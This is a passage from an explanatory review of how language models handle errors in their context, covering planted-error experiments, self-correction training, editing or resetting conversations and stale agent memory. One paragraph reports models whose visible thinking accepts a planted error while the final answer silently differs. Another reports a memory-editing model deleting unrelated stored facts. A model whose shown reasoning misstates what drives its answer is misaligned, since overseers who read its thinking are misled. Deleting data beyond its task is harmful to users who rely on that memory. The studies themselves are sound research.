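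In Tsui's main test, the models had not made most of the errors themselves. When Tsui took errors the models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. These errors are harder to catch because a model is most likely to make a mistake where its knowledge is weak. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many everyday mistakes a model could fix by looking again.

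### Recovering from an error while thinking

The best evidence that reasoning models can recover from errors comes from experiments that plant a mistake in the model's thinking and let the model continue. Von Recum and colleagues did this with nine open-weight models on 600 math, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and inserted a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. They then had the model continue from that point eight times, and counted the problem as solved if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

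One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is written in front of it. The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the conditions in the problem.

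All but the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, recovered almost every time on all three kinds of problems. Even after five wrong steps, with some of the model's own reasoning between those steps, the two strongest models solved more than 99% of the problems. A wrong step made the rest of the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote nearly five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step by another model, so the error did not cause the increase.

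Recovery depended more on which model continued the text than on the text itself. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of the problems when it took over reasoning that the smallest model had begun and the researchers had disturbed. The smallest model solved 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B, about the same as with its own reasoning.

Expressions of doubt seem to help. They made up about 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning and became much more common right after a planted error. Rewriting a correct trace in more confident language, without changing its content, halved the rate of doubt in what followed and lowered accuracy more consistently than the planted errors did.

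The two studies tested recovery under different conditions, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with contextual drag. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and the reasoning before the first planted error was the model's own and had led to a right answer. The drafts in the contextual drag study were complete wrong solutions to harder problems. Recovery from one bad step is weak evidence that a model can recover when its whole approach is wrong and it has no better one.

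A right final answer also doesn't prove that the model corrected its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's thinking, then compared the conclusion of the thinking with the model's final answer. On grade-school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output) explicitly corrected the error in their thinking less than 6% of the time. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, the thinking ended with a wrong answer and the model then gave the right one. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its thinking in 42.7% of these problems and 81.9% of a harder set.

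Phan and colleagues attribute the silent corrections to a hidden ability to detect errors. The models might instead have ignored their thinking and solved the problem again. This is less likely because the pattern persisted when the researchers hid the original question, but a model's thinking often repeats the numbers it needs to solve the problem. Either way, someone who read only the thinking would believe the model had accepted the error.

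Silent recovery was rare when the errors were the models' own. On ordinary grade-school problems, the published figures imply that when a model's thinking reached a wrong answer, its final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. This understates how well models handle their own errors, because it excludes mistakes they noticed and fixed while thinking. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured recovery from naturally occurring failures. On a set of competition math problems, thinking models recovered from 40.8% of failures, compared with 17.8% for models without extended thinking. On a logic test, however, the models without extended thinking recovered more often.

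Even thinking models therefore recover from natural errors much less often than from planted ones, where recovery is near-perfect. The largest models in the planted-error studies had 32 billion parameters, so the best models of late 2026 may do better on both kinds of error.

### Training models to correct themselves

Training data helps explain why models without extended thinking rarely correct themselves. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training examples. The typical example contained none in several ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. People usually leave their mistakes out of finished answers, so a model trained on those answers has few corrections to learn from.

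Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces. The model's blind spot shrank by 76% on average, and from 97% to 35% on grade-school math. Over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with math, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

Reinforcement learning can teach self-correction more directly. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model over several turns to improve on its first attempt. Von Recum and colleagues list it among the early signs that such training could improve self-correction in reasoning tasks. Many later reasoning models were trained with rewards for correct final answers, which can also reinforce checking and backtracking when they help the model answer correctly.

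Cheng and colleagues trained the third ability, continuing to reason without the error. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 examples with wrong drafts and 40,000 with correct ones. Each wrong draft was followed by a check that ended in "Incorrect" and then a solution the model had written without seeing the draft. Each correct draft was followed by a check that ended in "Correct" and then the draft's answer. They wanted to teach the model to start over after rejecting a draft and to rely on the draft otherwise.

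The table shows accuracy on the four sets of competition problems from the contextual drag study.

| Problem set | Number of problems | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 13 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| HMMT 2024 | 16 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 21 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% |

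The large gain was on AIME 2024, the smallest of the four problem sets. Training added about 9 points on average across the four sets, less than the roughly 22 points the untrained model had regained when its prompt didn't include the instruction to check the draft.

Training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. It may have become too ready to start over, or may have rejected drafts that were right. On AIME 2025, its accuracy after rejecting a wrong draft fell from 43.3% to 38.7%. On the other three sets, its accuracy after rejecting a draft rose by 11 to 24 points, so training did help it act on its own verdict on most sets.

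These methods were mainly for problems with a known answer. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct factual claims in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. Probes picked out individual claims and flagged those that were probably false. For each flagged claim, the model had to decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored the retraction or correction, and these scores served as rewards for reinforcement learning. The scoring probes had been trained to imitate the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro but were about 90 times cheaper to run.

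The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with, and 13 came from retracting or correcting flagged claims. The other 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections while the model was still writing the answer, which led it to make fewer false claims later on.

This is good evidence that a correction in the context can improve the text that follows, even if the original claim is still there. But the later text may have improved because the corrections made the model more careful in general, not because it stopped relying on the particular claim. The probes detected the errors, so the model didn't have to notice them itself. Much of the benefit also didn't require the training, since the untrained model reduced false claims by roughly 31% when it had the same probes and inserted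 its own corrections.

### What outside feedback adds

In Zhang's formula, a reliable signal that an answer is right reduces the harm rate to zero, because the model can stop there. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key as this signal, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5% instead of falling. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%, though part of this gain probably came from having several guesses at a multiple-choice question.

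Users don't normally have an answer key, but a programmer may have tests. Suppose a model writes a function to find the median of a list, and a test fails because the list 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 2.5 but gave 3. The model can see from this that its code has an error, probably in how it handles lists with an even number of items. Without the test, it would have to find the error by rereading its code with the same misunderstanding that caused it. Rerunning the test also shows whether the new version works for that list.

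Kamoi and colleagues consider feedback from running a program a fair use of outside information, because a program has to exist before anyone can run it. They are more critical of studies that let a model search the web only when it revises an answer. The model could have searched before giving its first answer, so the improvement may come from the search rather than from self-correction.

A test can only catch the errors it covers. In the online shop example, a model might correct the free-shipping threshold in one part of a program and leave the old figure in the part that calculates the bill. A test that checks only the corrected figure would pass, but one that checks the bill for a 60-dollar order would fail.

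## Trials of removing the error or starting afresh

A correction leaves the error in the context and relies on the model to disregard it. Users and software can also remove the error. The table lists the options in order of how much text they remove, starting with a notice, which removes nothing.

| Remedy | What it removes | What can still carry the error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a notice | Nothing | The error and everything built on it |
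| Edit the statement in place | The false statement | Later text based on it |
| Filter the history | The parts that look wrong | Wrong parts that look right |
| Drop the model's own turns | The model's earlier replies | The user's messages and files |
| Restart with a summary | Everything except the summary | The summary |
| Restart from the original request | Everything except the request | The request and the model's training |

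Remedies further down the table leave the error fewer places to survive, but they also discard more useful work.

### A notice compared with an edit

The benchmark ConcordBench supplied the 40 tasks in which a file changed right after an agent had read a false sentence in it. Besides the alert and the display of the old and new lines, Liu and colleagues tested Concord, software that repaired the agent's record of what it had read. Concord replaced the outdated passage in the context if the change was small, and otherwise left the passage out and made the agent read the file again.

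The table adds up the results of the three models, which gives 120 answers for each condition.

| After the file changed | Wrong answers out of 120 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 61 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 40 | 1.66 million |
| Old and new lines shown | 15 | 2.65 million |
| Record repaired | 0 | 1.42 million |
| False sentence never present | 0 | 0.92 million |

Repairing the record brought the residual influence R to 0 in all three models, compared with 0.56 to 0.70 for the alert.

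The alert was a weak correction because it included neither the new content nor a warning that the agent had relied on something false. The agent had to reopen the file to find the right answer. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it reopened the file after an alert, but in only 6 of the other 22. Most of the failures after an alert therefore seem to come from agents not reopening the file, though the agents that did may also have had easier questions.

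Showing both lines gave the agent the right content, but it still failed in some tasks. Those failures are better evidence that the old sentence competed with the new one. Showing both lines also used about 70% more tokens than giving no notice.

Concord's perfect score probably overstates how well editing works in general. The file changed back as soon as the agent had read it, so the agent had written almost nothing based on the false sentence. Concord doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions that an agent has already derived from outdated text. It also needs a source to compare the text with, and a claim the model invented has none. Liu and colleagues built both the method and the benchmark. The benchmark is also small, so even with no failures in 40 tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%.

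### Withdrawing a claim compared with deleting it

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared more of these remedies in a single experiment. Seven open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two tests, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers harder academic subjects. Over several turns, a user argued more and more insistently for a particular wrong answer. Shnaidman then tried different ways to undo this pressure.

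The main measure was the probability that the model gave the wrong answer the user had argued for, minus that probability in a clean context. This is C − N, the numerator of R, with probabilities instead of counted answers.

Telling the model to reset the conversation and ignore the user's earlier preference often left much of the effect in place. On MMLU-Pro, the probability of the wrong answer was still 0.66 above its clean level in Mistral-7B and 0.27 above it in Qwen2.5-14B. On TruthfulQA, the remaining effect in Qwen2.5-14B was small. Control conversations showed that neither the length of the dialogue nor a mere mention of the wrong answer explained the effect.

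Shnaidman then counted how many of the 14 combinations of model and test returned to their clean-context behavior by a strict standard. For example, accuracy could be at most one percentage point below its clean level.

| Remedy | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user withdraws the claim, a system message discounts it, or the model checks its own answer | 2 to 3 each |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
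| A reconstruction of the task and its facts replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Software deletes all the turns with pressure | 14 |

The last result is unsurprising, because deleting those turns roughly recreates the clean context. The summary's failures are more informative, because it was written to leave out the user's advocacy but still didn't fully restore three of the combinations.

In five combinations with a large remaining effect, Shnaidman deleted more and more of the turns with pressure. The models gradually improved, but returned to their clean behavior only when all of those turns were gone. Someone who rewinds a conversation therefore needs to go back to before the error first appeared, not just before its latest repetition.

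Withdrawing the claim had poor results, but the user said only that it was wrong, without giving the right answer. A correction did work when Shnaidman kept the whole conversation and added trusted evidence for the right answer. Accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, and the share of answers that followed the user's false claim fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. This is close to a best case because the evidence came from the benchmark itself, but the result suggests that deletion matters most when nobody knows the right answer yet.

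### Cleaning up a failed attempt

A failed solution may mix good steps with bad ones, so it can't simply be replaced with a true sentence. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up failed drafts before a model used them. In the first, the model revised the draft. In the second, it wrote a general strategy for the problem without seeing the draft, then used the strategy to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps.

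The table shows average accuracy across six open-weight models, calculated from the published results. The wrong-draft figures come from the prompt that did not ask models to check the draft, because the cleaning methods also left out that instruction.

| Task | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (competition math) | 59.2% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 57.5% |
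| GPQA Diamond (science) | 54.8% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| Reasoning about code | 69.1% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

Filtering recovered nearly all of the loss on the science questions but only about half on the code questions. Rewriting recovered the whole loss in math and just over a quarter of it in science. Cheng and colleagues consider filtering more robust and suggest that a wrong draft also influences the model while it is revising. The science results fit that view, but rewriting did slightly better than filtering on math and code.

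The averages also hide large differences between models. On the math problems, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with a filtered draft and 80.4% with no draft, so the draft may have contained something useful. GPT-OSS-20B did worse with a filtered draft (45.8%) than with none (58.6%).

Both methods at least double the computation needed to answer. For these six models, discarding the draft would on average have taken less computation and been about as accurate or more accurate. Filtering also lets the model work on the problem without the draft, so some of its benefit may come from that rather than from the steps it keeps. A fairer test would compare filtering with two fresh attempts.

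### Dropping older turns

Software can also remove text by age, without judging whether it is correct. In their running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues used a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns in the context. The smaller the window, the longer Gemma3-12B stayed accurate.

The task suits this method unusually well because the model needs only the last total, the new word and the dictionary to calculate the next total. An agent writing a program, by contrast, may need a function from thirty turns earlier. A smaller window also shortens the context, so the gain can't all be attributed to removing errors. If the latest total is wrong, it stays in the window, so the method can make new mistakes less likely but doesn't correct the sum.

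*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* examined how much conversation history models need. Four models, including GPT-5.2, continued real conversations from public collections using either the full history or a reduced version. GPT-5 then compared the replies without being told to prefer either kind of context.

Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked best and often beat the full history. Keeping only the last exchange was often enough. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality a little in the main test, but made little difference in a version where the tested model had written the earlier replies. Deleting the whole history lowered quality substantially. Models needed so little of the history partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

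In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for another method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting for measuring distance from the old code, which caused a bug, but it wrote a correct program when the old code was not in its context. A correction might not have helped, because the setting was not an error in the original program.

These results show that removing earlier replies does little harm, but they don't show how well it repairs errors, because the researchers didn't specifically select conversations that contained mistakes. Some messages also can't be answered without the earlier replies, such as a complaint that the second reference in the model's list doesn't work. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* therefore proposes a classifier that decides, for each message, whether to include the earlier replies.

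### Restarting with the same information

When users revealed a task in pieces, one remedy was to repeat all the earlier details in every new message, which left the model's old answers in the conversation. GPT-4o then averaged 65.3 and GPT-4o-mini 61.8. Compared with giving the model all the details in a single list in a new conversation, this closed only about a fifth of the gap for GPT-4o and a third for GPT-4o-mini. Restating the details once at the end had closed about half.

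The researchers who ran this experiment advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it into a list, then take that list to a new conversation. This is sensible advice, but the researchers tested a list they had prepared themselves from the original instruction. A model that writes the list at the end of a confused conversation may include its own wrong assumptions as if they were the user's requirements, so the user should check it first.

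*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) offers a simple model of why restarting can be worth the trouble. A task has T steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. The chance of an error at each step is ε₀ in a clean context and a higher value, ε₁, when the context contains a failed attempt. The chances of success are then:

Clean attempt: p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ

Attempt after a failure: p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the error rate per step is 5% in a clean context and 10% when the context contains a failed attempt. A clean attempt succeeds 60% of the time, but a retry in the same context succeeds only 35% of the time. Two clean attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success, while three attempts in the same context give 83%, because only the first is clean. In this example, clearing the context helps slightly more than an extra attempt.

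The calculation assumes that clean attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the model fails because it doesn't know something, a second clean attempt will probably fail as well. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt only does harm, but it may contain useful steps or show which approach to avoid.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

A complete restart discards the correct parts of a conversation along with the error. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) tried to find the error so that they could remove it and keep the rest. Their method, Loci, works on conversations in which an assistant narrows down what a user wants from a known list of possibilities.

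Each time the user answers a question, the assistant rules out some possibilities. If it later makes a wrong guess, or no possibilities are left, it must have misinterpreted an earlier answer. Loci considers each remaining possibility and works out which of the recorded answers would have to be wrong if that were what the user wanted. An answer's score is the total probability of the possibilities it rules out:

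Score of answer i = Σ b(x), summed over every possibility x that answer i rules out

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants x, given the recorded answers and the chance that each is wrong.

Suppose the assistant is trying to identify an animal and has recorded that it is a bird, can fly and lives in Antarctica. The list contains only a penguin, a parrot and a leopard seal, and none of them fits all three answers. If each recorded answer has a 90% chance of being right, the penguin and the parrot each get a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, because each contradicts one answer. The seal contradicts two and gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 47%, 47% and 5%.

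The penguin and the seal can't fly, so the score for "can fly" is 53%. The scores for "lives in Antarctica" and "is a bird" are 47% and 5%. Loci would rank "can fly" as the most likely error, but only narrowly, so it would be wise to check with the user before removing it. The full method removes an answer only when its score is high, asks the user about it when the score is moderate, and otherwise leaves the record alone.

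Morosini and colleagues compared Loci with a complete restart and with asking the user to confirm earlier answers, most recent first. They measured how many more interactions the assistant needed after its first failure.

| Task | Restart | Check latest answers first | Loci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions with planted errors | 63.8 | 13.8 | 10.0 |
| Identifying one of 200 birds, with planted errors | 428.4 | 25.8 | 20.5 |
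| Twenty questions with the model's own errors | 41.8 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Bookings and other requests, with planted errors | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Restarting did so badly in the guessing games partly because the assistant kept making errors. In the versions with planted errors, the chance of a misinterpretation was between 10% and 50% at each turn, both before and after the restart. At 30%, a new run of six questions has only a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of avoiding an error, so restarting makes more sense when errors are rare.

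Restarting also did better when lost information was easy to recover. In the bookings task, where the assistant could ask directly about a requirement such as the price or area, restarting took fewer interactions than checking the latest answers first.

Loci had advantages it wouldn't have in an ordinary chat, since the list of possibilities was complete, the user's goal didn't change, and the user always answered correctly when asked to confirm something. But the study also tested a simpler approach, in which Llama-3.1-8B ranked its own earlier interpretations in the conversations with natural errors by how likely they were to need repair. With the same checking procedure, Loci's ranking led to 41% fewer extra interactions than the model's own. A small model that has misunderstood the user may be bad at identifying where the misunderstanding began.

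### When a fresh start repeats the error

A reset returns the model to N, its rate of error-consistent answers in a clean context, and N may be high. Suppose a model gives a wrong date for a battle in 80% of new conversations. If a user clears the conversation and asks again, R is 0 because the earlier answer no longer has any influence, but the model will probably give the same wrong date.

This can happen when a model has learned something false, as with Gemini's search for tea in *Pokémon Blue*, or when the request is ambiguous and the model tends to misinterpret it in the same way. The new context then needs to contain the right information or an instruction that rules out the old interpretation.

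Woo and colleagues found that agents could fail to stop after a failed exchange was removed from the context. When an error can't be fixed, the agent needs to know that trying again won't help. The researchers designed a further experiment that kept the exchange and put guidance about the error in a new user message, partly to see whether this would help Llama-3.1 stop when it met such an error.

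### What a memory file brings back

Many agents save notes for later sessions, so a new context may start with a false statement already in it. The agent may have written an error into its notes, or a note may have since become outdated.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six short notes about a business. Each note linked to the record it came from, and the agent could open two records before deciding. One note said that a targeted discount had led to a loss of customers and must not be used again. In some runs, a newer record had lifted this ban, and an agent that opened the note's source would see both the original record and the newer one.

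Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the source of this note in only 20% of runs. In the runs where the ban was out of date, 77% of decisions still followed it. But when an agent chose to open the source, it followed the newer record in all 32 runs. When software used one of the agent's two checks to open the source, the number of decisions that followed the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

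These agents mostly used their checks on other notes and never saw the correction, rather than reading it and keeping their old belief. They checked the source of the ban in 89% of runs when they could open four records, compared with 17% when they could open two. In a version with three notes that stated limits, telling agents to prioritize checking such notes raised the share of up-to-date decisions by 89 percentage points. Showing the date of each note's latest record didn't clearly help. Nakayashiki designed the situation so that the outdated ban blocked a tempting option, and the results don't show how often this happens in practice.

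Even a memory that contains the right information can cause errors if it also keeps the old version. Murshed (2026) studied this in *StaleBench* with 892 facts that had changed over time. For example, a memory may contain one statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and another that he rides for TotalEnergies. A search for his current team matches both about equally well. Across the test facts, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time.

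Murshed then compared two memories that always returned the same current statement first. One had overwritten the old versions, while the other returned them further down the list. The table shows how often a model gave the current answer.

| What the model saw | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old versions overwritten | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Old versions included, no dates | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Old versions included, with dates | 98.3% | 95.7% |

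Without dates, the models had no reliable way to tell which statement was current, so the low scores don't show that they ignored a correction. Murshed excluded statements that explicitly retract an earlier one. But overwriting the old version or dating both versions is useful for any memory that records corrections.

Memory systems don't always apply such fixes properly. Graphiti marked most old facts as outdated, but its default search ignored the marks. In a test with 150 facts, making the search use them raised answer accuracy from 59% to 89%. Overwriting has risks too. In Murshed's version of a method called ERASE, a model decided which stored facts to rewrite or delete when new information arrived. When that model was Qwen2.5-14B, it sometimes deleted facts about unrelated people or organizations.

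### Clearing, rewinding and compacting

According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor clear or compress old tool outputs and thinking, and shorten the history when the context window fills up. Users can also reset the context themselves by deleting the conversation (clearing), replacing it with a summary (compacting), or returning to an earlier point and removing everything after it (rewinding).

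Automatically shortening the context saves space but isn't designed to repair mistakes. If it happens after an unnoticed error, the summary can include the error but leave out the text that would have helped someone spot it. Even after the user has corrected the error, the summary may mention the old claim or include a plan based on it. Reading the summary before continuing, and checking any notes the agent will load into the next session, can help catch these problems.

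Rewinding keeps the good work that came before the error, but only if someone knows where the error began. It may also leave changes outside the conversation in place. For example, if an agent wrote a wrong value to a file, it could read that value again after the user rewinds. Clearing has the same weakness, so the user needs to repair the files as well as the context.

### Choosing between correcting, editing and restarting

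Suppose an agent is writing the billing program for the online shop and has recorded the free-shipping threshold as 100 dollars instead of 50. If the user notices right away, the best choice is to edit the record or rewind to just before the error, because nothing else depends on it yet.

The choice is harder if the agent has already written several functions and a plan. The user has three options, with invented costs and risks:

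| Option | Time needed | Chance that a wrong shipping fee remains |
|---|---|---|
| State the right threshold and continue | 2 minutes | 20% |
| Edit the threshold and redo the work that used it | 15 minutes | 5% |
| Restart from a checked request | 60 minutes | 5% |

If an unnoticed wrong fee would take H minutes to fix later, the expected total time is 2 + 0.2H minutes for correcting and 15 + 0.05H minutes for editing. Correcting therefore takes less time on average when H is below about 87 minutes, and editing takes less when H is above that. Restarting is never the best choice here, because it takes longer than editing and is no safer.

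That changes if nobody knows which parts of the program used the old threshold. If editing then leaves a 15% chance of a wrong fee, correcting is best when H is below 260 minutes, editing is best between 260 and 450, and restarting is best above that.

A test can make the decision easier. The user could state the right threshold, then spend a minute checking the bill for a 60-dollar order. If the test would catch any wrong fee, and the user edits the program only when the test fails, the expected time is 2 + 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 minutes, plus a little for the chance that the edit fails too. This is much faster than restarting, but the test must cover every part of the program that calculates a shipping fee.
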